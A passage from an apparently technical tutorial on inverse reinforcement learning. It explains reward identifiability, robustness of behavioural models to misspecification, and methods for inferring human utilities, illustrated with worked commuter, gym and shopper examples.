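Someone with $R_{\text{eat}}$ likes salad, while someone with $R_{\text{arrive}}$ likes reaching the salad bar, gets nothing from the salad and hates leaving hungry. Outside the doughnut shop, walking on is worth 8.1 to both of them ($0.9^2\times10$ under $R_{\text{eat}}$ and $0.9\times9$ under $R_{\text{arrive}}$). At the bar, eating beats leaving by 10 for both, so the two people behave identically at every point.

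The other change is *redistribution over next states*, which alters the reward for particular outcomes but not the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose the bar serves fresh salad on half of evenings and wilted salad on the rest. A person who gets a reward of 10 from fresh salad and 0 from wilted salad expects 5 from a visit. So does a person with the opposite tastes, and since neither can choose which salad the bar serves, both visit equally often.

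### What each standard model determines

Skalse and Abate analysed optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour and a third model, *maximum causal entropy* (MCE). An MCE principal maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha\,H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy in the current state, a measure of how random the choice is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. One reason to model people this way is that someone prone to mistakes may avoid plans that leave no room for error. They might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections.

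Under the Boltzmann and MCE models, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, which are the only changes to the reward that leave the behaviour the same. We can also infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent makes mistakes. The Boltzmann commuter with $\beta=1$ walks on with probability 69% and buys a doughnut with probability 23%. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, which is the difference between the two actions' values, 8.1 and 7.

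This is enough to rank every policy correctly in the environment where the learner observed the person, because neither model leaves any ambiguity beyond shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by these transformations.

A principal who always acts optimally reveals less about their utility than one who makes mistakes, as long as the learner has the right model of the mistakes. An optimal commuter goes to the salad bar every evening, which shows that salad is best but not whether a doughnut beats going home. Under the optimality model, the learner can determine only which actions are best in each state, and even that only if the principal sometimes takes every action that ties for best. If someone always takes the same one of two equally good routes, the learner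 cannot tell that the routes are tied.

Economists found the same limit in their models of sequential choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work and to later work in machine learning. Both fields often add a normalisation, a convention that picks one reward from the set. Setting the reward for arriving anywhere to zero would select $R_{\text{eat}}$, while setting the reward for eating salad to zero would select $R_{\text{arrive}}$. Either convention gives a unique answer, but the commuter's behaviour can't show which one is true of them.

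### Using the reward in a different environment

The choice between $R_{\text{eat}}$ and $R_{\text{arrive}}$ matters once the assistant plans with a different discount factor. At 0.8, walking on is worth 6.4 under $R_{\text{eat}}$, which makes the doughnut better, but $0.8\times9=7.2$ under $R_{\text{arrive}}$, which makes the salad better. A learner could not know which to order even after watching the commuter forever at a discount factor of 0.9.

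Redistribution causes the same problem when the dynamics change. If the bar improves and serves fresh salad on 90% of evenings, a visit becomes worth 9 to the person who likes fresh salad and 1 to the person who likes it wilted. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward pays 1 for each of these outcomes, while another pays −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If the values for moving left are the negatives of these, the agent moves right under both rewards. On a grid that isn't slippery, only the straight moves occur, so the agent moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

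To state how bad this can get, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards, treating each reward as a list of numbers. It first removes any difference due to shaping or redistribution, then scales both rewards to the same length, then takes half the straight-line distance between them. Without the scaling, multiplying every reward by 1,000 would move the list a long way although it changes no choice, and a list of tiny rewards would be very close to its own negative, which reverses every choice. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. Two rewards at an angle of 60 degrees are 0.5 apart. Up to constant factors, the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much a person could lose if an assistant followed one reward when the other was true, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

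Their transfer theorems show that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones at all, even slightly in a single state, then the rewards that fit the observed behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum. This holds for every policy the learner might have observed. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided that in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next. The theorems apply to all three standard models, and to any other model in which redistribution (for the dynamics) or shaping (for the discount factor) leaves behaviour unchanged.

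But a small change does this much damage only when the rewards are strange. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.9 and the assistant plans with 0.89. Under $R_{\text{eat}}$, walking on is still the best choice, at 7.9. A different reward can fit the same behaviour and make the doughnut better, but it has to be something like −180 for arriving at the salad bar and 210 for eating there. Few people would find this a plausible description of a commuter. A learner with a limit on the size of rewards, or a prior against huge rewards that nearly cancel, would have a smaller worst case. The theorems rule out any guarantee based on behaviour alone, but they provide little information about how often a sensible learner would go badly wrong.

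### When a wrong model does no harm

Suppose the learner assumes $f$ but the principal behaves according to another model $g$. The learner sees the policy $g(R)$ and finds a reward that would produce it under $f$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *robust* to $g$ if this reward is always equivalent to the true reward $R$. They also require that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and that the learner would always find a reward equivalent to $R$ if $f$ were correct.

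Whether two rewards count as equivalent depends on the purpose. A strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, while a looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies. Under either standard, if the assumed mapping $f$ is good enough when correct, it is robust to exactly those true mappings $g$ that amount to replacing the true reward with an equivalent one and then applying $f$. The learner may then infer a reward that differs from the true one, but only in ways that don't matter for the purpose.

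For the strict requirement, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong $\beta$. If the commuter's true $\beta$ is 3 and the learner assumes 1, the learner will see that the commuter rarely errs and infer that the gap between walking on and the doughnut is 3.3 instead of 1.1. Every other gap also triples, so the order of the policies is still right. This holds even if the true $\beta$ depends on the person's reward, so that people with different tastes are noisy to different degrees. The error would matter if an assistant had to weigh the commuter's salad against someone else's lunch, because the commuter would seem to care three times as much as they do.

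This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' result on the assumed $\beta$, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a learner that can consider every reward function, including the tripled one. A learner that has seen only three purchases, or that has only two candidate utilities of fixed size, can't compensate for the error by rescaling.

When only the optimal policies matter, many more errors are harmless. The Boltzmann model is then robust to any model that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely in each state. For example, a commuter might walk on to the salad bar 50% of the time, go home 30% of the time and buy a doughnut 20% of the time, despite preferring the doughnut to going home. The learner would rank going home above the doughnut but still find that salad is best. If the salad bar closed, though, the learner would wrongly send the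 commuter home.

Many familiar human failings violate this condition. For example, the tempted commuter and the misinformed commuter fail it because the action each takes most often isn't the best one.

The Boltzmann and MCE models are both standard and leave the same ambiguity in the reward, but a learner can't safely use one in place of the other. Suppose a commuter can have a doughnut worth 1 now, or walk one step to a food court with three equally good stalls, each worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the food court is worth only 0.45. But an MCE commuter with $\alpha=1$ also values the random choice between stalls, which raises the food court's value to 1.44, so they go there 61% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will wrongly conclude that the food court is better than the doughnut.

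| Assumed model | Harmless errors if the order of all policies matters | Harmless errors if only the optimal policies matter |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A wrong $\beta$ | Any model that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions likeliest |
| MCE | A wrong $\alpha$ | Some others, with no simple description |
| Optimal | None: even the right model does not give the order | None |

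The optimality model fails because it has no slack. It reads the actions a person takes as exactly the best ones, so if the true model produces any other set of actions, the learner infers the wrong optimal policies. The Boltzmann model records more than an assistant needs, such as the size of each gap, and an error there can leave the optimal policy untouched. (A problem with one state and two actions is an exception for the order of policies, since there the best action already settles the order.)

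### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Neither the Boltzmann nor the MCE model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the looser requirement. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in either doesn't guarantee a small error in the learned reward. For any error in the discount factor, in any non-trivial environment, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned and the true reward can hold. The same is true of any error in the dynamics.

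This follows from the transfer theorems. Suppose the person discounts at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. Any discount factor the assistant later uses will differ from at least one of these. If it differs from the person's, then people whose rewards are opposites for the assistant's purposes can behave identically, and no single learned reward is close to both. If it differs from the learner's, then rewards that the learner regards as equally good fits can be opposites. This is a problem in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to determine later which one produced a given policy.

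Skalse and Abate also show that the learner may infer a very wrong reward if its estimate of the policy is slightly off, as any estimate from a finite sample will be. This applies to every model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes in behaviour. The proof depends on a person who is almost indifferent. If two options differ by 0.02 in reward and $\beta=1$, the person picks the better one 50.5% of the time, and an error of one percentage point reverses the learned preference. The distance between the true and learned rewards is 1, but the person loses only 0.02 by getting the worse option. They acknowledge that such rewards are unlikely and that it would be natural to exclude them.

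*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. This doesn't mean that it always does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove a more hopeful bound on the error, but they assume that a single reward fits the data best, which shaping rules out here.

People may not have a constant discount factor. Psychologists often find that hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues' model uses, describes them better. It weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym example to show how this can lead a person to abandon a plan. Buying a membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits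 one step later have a reward of $30$. With $k=1$, the full plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the outset. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better.

What the person does depends on how they deal with this reversal:

- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise.
- A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, so they join and then go home.
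- A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never joins.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour with a constant discount factor must infer that the naive person enjoys buying gym memberships, because they go straight home afterwards and get nothing else from the purchase.

Even with the right model, the learned reward can lead to the wrong policy. Skalse and Abate built a Boltzmann version of each type and assumed that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In any non-trivial environment of this kind, every true reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant discount factor $\gamma$. The only exception is when the person's weight on the next step, relative to the present, equals $\gamma$. For the gym example this weight is 1/2. People often want an assistant that plans more patiently than they do, but such an assistant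 can't rely on the learned reward. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the question of how large the error becomes when the learner assumes the wrong discount function.

### Observing the person in several environments

Collecting behaviour under different conditions can reduce the remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that MCE behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

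In their setting a reward depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome, so $R_{\text{arrive}}$ gives a reward of 9 for setting out on the last stretch to the salad bar, whether or not the commuter gets there. Suppose roadworks now turn back half of the people who try, and those people go home with nothing. The value of walking on from the doughnut shop falls from 8.1 to 4.05 for someone with $R_{\text{eat}}$ but stays at 8.1 for someone with $R_{\text{arrive}}$. If both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, they behaved identically before the roadworks, but can now be told apart because the one with $R_{\text{eat}}$ walks on 4% of the time and the other still does so 69% of the time.

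The method does not work for every pair of environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that it fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in one environment and a different potential in the other can produce the same new reward, because that reward would fit both sets of behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this condition into a matrix rank test that researchers can run in advance, and proves that passing it is both necessary and sufficient. It also gives conditions under which the data allow good planning in a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

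Without the assumption that outcomes don't affect the reward, two environments may not be enough to determine it. If the salad might be fresh, wilted or sold out, and the commuter cares which, two environments supply only two averages of three unknown values. Some change to those values will leave both averages the same but alter the average in a third environment.

A learner that can choose the environments needs fewer of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner that can set the dynamics freely can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a logarithmic number of experiments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a fixed list of available dynamics, such as in a robotics lab where changing an object's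 weight is easy but a skilled operator's time is expensive. Their learner tries each environment in turn and then concentrates on those it would learn most from. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. They also proved that its worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, although some error may never go away in an environment outside the list.

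All of this depends on the person having the same reward in every environment, and on the learner knowing the dynamics and how the person responds to them. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how randomly the person acts. If the person departs from the assumed model, their guarantees gain an error term proportional to how suboptimal the person is. A new environment can also change the mapping. The commuter may not have heard about the roadworks, and would then walk on as often as before even if they only wanted the salad. A learner that assumed the commuter knew about the roadworks would conclude that they enjoyed the walk.

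### Choosing cautiously among the rewards that fit

When no more data is available, the learner can take the ambiguity into account in what it does. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the *feasible set* $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every reward that fits the feedback. They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the action, policy or estimate $x$ whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest:

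$$x^*\in\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,x).$$

The loss $L(r,x)$ depends on the application. For planning, it is the regret of policy $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

The earlier assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.8 can't tell $R_{\text{eat}}$ from $R_{\text{arrive}}$. If it orders salad, it loses 0.6 when $R_{\text{eat}}$ is true. If it orders a doughnut, it loses 0.2 when $R_{\text{arrive}}$ is true. Ordering salad a quarter of the time makes the expected loss 0.15 in either case, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application. The assistant can go ahead if 0.15 is acceptable. Otherwise, it needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

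Knowing the uninformativeness is often more useful than knowing that a reward is ambiguous. The transfer theorems put small and large changes of discount factor in the same category, whereas the uninformativeness depends on how much the assistant could lose and on which rewards the learner admits. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to the range from 0 to 1, which excludes very large rewards that nearly cancel. Without a limit like this, the worst case in the commuter's problem would have no upper bound.

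The designers must know the application in advance, because a choice that is safe for one purpose may be poor for another. If the purpose is simply to output a reward, the most cautious answer may lie outside the feasible set, because a compromise between rewards that fit the behaviour may not fit it. The optimisation can also be hard, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only the task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. Because the rule uses no probabilities, it gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a plausible one.

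Above all, the true reward has to be in the feasible set, which requires a correct model of the feedback. If a learner treats the tempted commuter as Boltzmann-rational, every reward in its set makes the doughnut the best choice, so the cautious policy is to buy doughnuts. The learner could instead assume only that the person's policy falls short of the best by at most some amount $t$, which is one kind of feedback that Lazzati and Metelli include. A commuter who always buys the doughnut gives up $8.1-7=1.1$, so $R_{\text{eat}}$ stays in the set if $t$ is at least 1.1. But a larger $t$ adds more rewards to the set and raises the worst-case loss, and the learner can't tell from the commuter's purchases how large $t$ should be.

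## Measured effects of assuming the wrong model of the person

Worst-case theorems show how far a wrong behavioural model can mislead a learner, but not how far it usually does. This is hard to measure with real people, because scoring the learner's answer requires knowing what each person wants, and finding that out requires a model of the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided the problem by choosing the rewards and biases of simulated people.

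### Writing a bias as a change to the Bellman equation

The equation for $Q^*$ given earlier is one form of the *Bellman equation*. Another form gives the value of a state, which is the value of the best action there:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Chan and colleagues simulated a biased planner by changing one part of the equation, with a number that sets the strength of the bias.

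| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noise | Boltzmann choice replaces the maximum |
| Transition function | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem almost certain |
| Transition function | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains |
| Sum of rewards | Attention to extremes | The best moment on a path replaces the total |
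| Discounting | Myopia | The person uses a lower $\gamma$, or plans only $h$ steps ahead |

An optimist, for example, plans with distorted transition probabilities:

$$T_\omega(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\omega\,(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s'))}.$$

At $\omega=0$ the person's beliefs are accurate, and a positive $\omega$ makes them overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Suppose a commuter can buy a doughnut worth 7 or enter a salad bar that serves fresh salad, worth 10, on half of evenings and wilted salad, worth 0, on the rest. The salad bar is worth 5 on average, so an accurate planner buys the doughnut. With $\omega=0.1$, the commuter puts the chance of fresh salad at 73%, values the bar at 7.3 and goes in. A learner that knows the doughnut's value but assumes the commuter is an accurate planner will conclude that fresh salad is worth at least 14.

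### Mistaking bias for noise

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner watched the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps at a time and computed an exact posterior over the rewards. Its score was the *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that gives all 64 rewards equal probability scores 4.16.

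When the learner assumed Boltzmann choice with $\beta=10$ and the person had one of the other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, if the commuter prefers salad but thinks the salad bar is shut, the learner that was 99.998% sure after five purchases that the commuter preferred doughnuts has a log loss of 11, compared with 0.69 for a learner that ignored the purchases and stayed at 50%.

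Assuming the wrong model also hurt the learner's performance far more than the biases themselves did. With the right model, the learner's score varied only modestly from one bias to another. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat one that assumed Boltzmann choice. This was true even when the learner confused two forms of myopia, treating someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead as someone with a low discount factor, or the reverse.

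### Why a biased person can reveal more

When the learner modelled a bias correctly, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In the random problems, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse, so the result shows only that a bias can help.

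Behaviour is informative when it changes with the reward. Noise reveals differences in value that optimal behaviour hides, and systematic bias can reveal them too.

In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a car has to merge between two others. The driver cares about keeping up speed, and the learner has to infer which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead merge if the weight is low, but go off the road to overtake if it is high. The four weights are equally likely at first, so the learner starts with 1.386 nats of uncertainty. Watching the seven-step driver removed 0.004 nats, while watching the three-step driver removed 0.696.

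The learner in this experiment knew the exact planning horizon, which no one would know for a real driver. Driving performance also varied less than the accuracy of the inferred reward. With a second inference method, the similarity between the true and inferred weights (1 for a perfect match) was 0.999 at three steps and 0.350 at seven, but a car that followed the inferred weights achieved 94% and 86% of the best possible return, respectively.

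### How reward error grows with model error

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, described each reward by a list of numbers $\theta$ and measured the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred $\theta$. They measured the model error by the *KL divergence* $D$, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. If a person picks salad 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, $D$ is 0.026.

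Their first result is a worst case for problems with continuous actions. However small the limit on $D$, there is a person within that limit whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ sets whether low or high numbers are more rewarding. The person makes Boltzmann choices, as the learner assumes, except that when $\theta$ is almost 0 they greatly overvalue a tiny interval of numbers around 1. If the learner then sees a single choice of 1, it infers that $\theta$ is about 1 when it is almost 0, which is as wrong as it could be.

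Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. The example supports their view, since the person in it is about a billion times more likely to pick from the interval than the model predicts. To keep $D$ at 0.01, the interval must also be so narrow that the person picks from it only about once in 2,000 choices.

Their second result is a bound on the expected reward error under two conditions:

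$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $D$ is the average model error over the states the person visits. The first condition is that a single reward fits the data best. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere as $\theta$ varies.

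With unlimited data, the learner settles on the reward at which its model diverges least from the person's behaviour. If the true reward is a distance $d$ from that point, the curvature implies that the divergence at the true reward is at least $cd^2/2$. That divergence is $D$, so $cd^2/2$ cannot exceed $D$.

Suppose salad is worth 0.85 more than a doughnut to someone. A Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ predicts that they will pick salad 70% of the time, but they pick it 80% of the time, so the learner infers a gap of 1.39, a squared error of 0.29. If the learner considers only gaps up to 1.39 in either direction, $c$ is 0.16 and the bound is 0.32, close to the actual error. If it considers gaps up to 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the bound rises to 7.7, although the error is the same. This second bound is loose because someone with a very strong preference almost always makes the same choice,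 so their behaviour barely changes as the preference grows stronger.

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this result:

- **The distance measure.** Without rescaling, the distance between two rewards says little about whether they favour the same choices. In the example above, an error of 0.54 in the gap does not change which food an assistant should serve. An assistant that infers −0.1 when the truth is 0.1 has a smaller error, 0.2, and serves the wrong food.
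- **The unique best fit.** Most real problems violate this assumption. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it is strong, but treat ambiguity as a separate problem.
- **Log-concavity.** Skalse and Abate call this condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds. It fails if an action is best at low and high values of $\theta$ but not in between. Hong and colleagues give an example of this on a grid of just nine squares.

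Because of the first two objections, the bound applies only to problems where designers have already reduced the reward to a few unknown numbers on a meaningful scale. The same restriction lets Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor, even though Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in it can be disastrous. The disastrous cases depend on potential shaping, which the assumption of a unique reward excludes. Even then, the guarantee can be too weak to use. For a commuter with three actions, rewards of up to 10, and a true discount factor of 0.9 that the learner takes to be 0.89, Hong and colleagues' formula guarantees only that $D$ is at most 55.

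Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula, because reward error stayed small in all of them when $D$ was small. On three small grids, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from a simulated person who was myopic or underestimated the chance of slipping. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer where the landing pad was from a pilot who misjudged the craft's acceleration or was still learning to fly.

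Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these flights and used it in place of a real person. As they mixed more of this program into the learner's model, the reward error fell steadily. This is good evidence that ordinary human clumsiness does not resemble the worst case. But each task had only one unknown number, and mixing in the same program guaranteed that the learner's model moved in the right direction. Designers who improve a model by guesswork have no such guarantee.

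### Fitting the rationality coefficient to each kind of feedback

A designer who cannot identify a person's biases can at least measure how reliable their feedback is. Ghosal and colleagues kept the Boltzmann model but fitted $\beta$ separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. To calibrate $\beta$, they gave the person a known reward to pursue, collected feedback and chose the value that made this feedback most probable. They then used that value to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

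In simulations on a grid of coloured tiles, overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it. When the person was far noisier than the default of $\beta=1$ implies, a learner that assumed the default did much worse than one that fitted $\beta$, which nearly matched a learner that knew the true value. When the person was more reliable than the default implies, the default learner chose almost equally good policies, although it estimated the reward values less accurately. A high $\beta$ penalises the true reward exponentially, but only when the person makes a mistake. If someone always picks the best option, the true reward makes their choice the most likely one whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. Some of the damage that Chan and colleagues measured may also have come from their choice of $\beta=10$, which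 treats mistakes as very unlikely.

Fitting $\beta$ can help even when the person's errors are not random. For a simulated person who was both myopic and drawn to extremes, Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is no better than random. Regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner, and 0.05 for a learner with the exact model of the biases. Fitting did not help when the person was optimistic, partly because the best $\beta$ varied with the reward, so a value measured on one task did not suit the next. Asking the person to compare two complete routes might work better, because false beliefs about what will happen can distort a person's plans but do not affect such a comparison.

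Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons across five known rewards. They deliberately made demonstrating difficult: the game moved six steps a second, and the player's piece kept sliding if they did not press a key. The learner fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Compared with using the default $\beta$, fitting it reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people.

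Like any estimate from tasks with known rewards, the fitted $\beta$ applies to other tasks only if the person makes the same kinds of error in them. Someone who earns points for stepping on green tiles has no reason to be tempted by the red ones, so their $\beta$ is little help in predicting how often they give in to temptations such as a doughnut.

Ghosal and colleagues found that whether a demonstration reveals more than a comparison depends on $\beta$, even though the person chooses from many more options in a demonstration. Suppose a diner values one dish on a 20-dish menu at 1 and the other 19 at 0, and the favourite is equally likely to be any of four dishes. A demonstration is an order from the full menu, and a comparison is a choice between two of the four candidates.

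| Diner's $\beta$ | Information from an order | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

A careless diner usually orders one of the 16 dishes that could not be the favourite, so the learner learns nothing from the order. The comparison leaves out those dishes. A careful diner usually orders the favourite, but half of all comparisons do not include it.

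A single $\beta$ for each kind of feedback may still be too coarse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own rationality value, because a person showing a robot what to do may attend to some features and neglect others. It uses one set of values for the first demonstrations and another for those people give after the robot draws their attention to a neglected feature.

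### Being wrong about the available options

Even with the right $\beta$, a learner can misread a choice if it is wrong about the alternatives, as with the misinformed commuter. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and never notices a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

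With one more packet, the inference can reverse completely. Suppose three packets of the same peanuts cost \$3, \$5 and \$8. The shopper notices only the \$5 and \$8 packets and buys the one for \$5. The learner considers two utilities equally likely. A thrifty shopper loses one unit of utility for each dollar of the price, and a showy shopper gains one. With $\beta=1$ and the correct pair of options, a thrifty shopper buys the \$5 packet with probability

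$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-8}}=0.95,$$

and a showy shopper does so with probability 0.05. The learner should therefore be 95% sure that the shopper is thrifty. If it thinks that the choice was between the \$3 and \$5 packets, the probabilities become 0.12 and 0.88, and it is 88% sure that the shopper is showy.

| Packets the learner thinks the shopper considered | Probability that the shopper is thrifty |
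|---|---|
| \$5 and \$8 (correct) | 95% |
| \$3, \$5 and \$8 | 72% |
| \$5 only | 50% |
| \$3 and \$5 | 12% |

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. The simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of options, while the robot assumed they had chosen from a different set. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set, so it is negative when the error helped.

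| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only part of the person's set | 0.04 |
| Yes | The person's set and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the person's set | −0.001 |
| No | The person's set and more | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps the person's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did not matter. Only the bottom row allows a reversal like the shopper's, because there the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. The mean for that row is an unreliable estimate because one of its 24 cases, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the total. The results in the first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the two sets turns a case in one row into a case in the other. The person makes the same choice from either set, so any loss from one error means an equal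 gain from the opposite error.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. In the peanut example, a learner that includes all three packets is less sure than it should be, but still favours the right answer. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and cannot help spilling at least three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks their best available option, overestimating the options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them can at worst prevent it from learning anything.

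The two recommendations fit different situations. A large set is fairly safe when the person could choose the best option, as in the second row of the table. The person carrying the coffee could not, so they belong in the fourth row, where using a large set led to worse results. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisy copies of it. Most of these movements spill even more coffee, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup upright. It could infer the same about someone who tilted the cup on purpose to pour some coffee out.

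## Estimating the person's decision process together with the utility

A learner can estimate the person's biases along with the utility instead of fixing a behavioural model in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out when every planner is possible. Each method below therefore adds an assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they add.

### From a family of planners to a joint estimate

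The designers begin by choosing a family of planners with adjustable parameters. In the family that Evans and colleagues chose, a person has a utility for each place they could eat, beliefs about which places are open, a noise parameter that works like $\beta$, and a discount rate $k$. They also have a type: they may not discount at all, or they may be a naive or a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. If an action in state $s$ lies $d$ steps in the future, its value is

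$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a)=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

The naive and sophisticated types from the gym example differ only in the delay they use to predict $a'$, their own next action. A naive person uses $d+1$, and a sophisticated person uses zero, the delay that will apply when they choose that action.

The learner then simulates every member of the family. Suppose the doughnut shop is three steps along the main road and the salad bar is two steps beyond it. A back road reaches the salad bar in six steps and avoids the doughnut shop. For a commuter with $k=1$ who values salad at 12 and a doughnut at 6, salad by the main road is initially worth $12/6=2$, salad by the back road $12/7\approx1.7$, and the doughnut $6/4=1.5$. But outside the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the salad only $12/3=4$.

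| Commuter | Back road open | Back road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers salad, does not discount | Main road, salad | Main road, salad |
| Prefers salad, naive | Main road, doughnut | Main road, doughnut |
| Prefers salad, sophisticated | Back road, salad | Main road, doughnut |
| Prefers doughnuts, any type | Main road, doughnut | Main road, doughnut |

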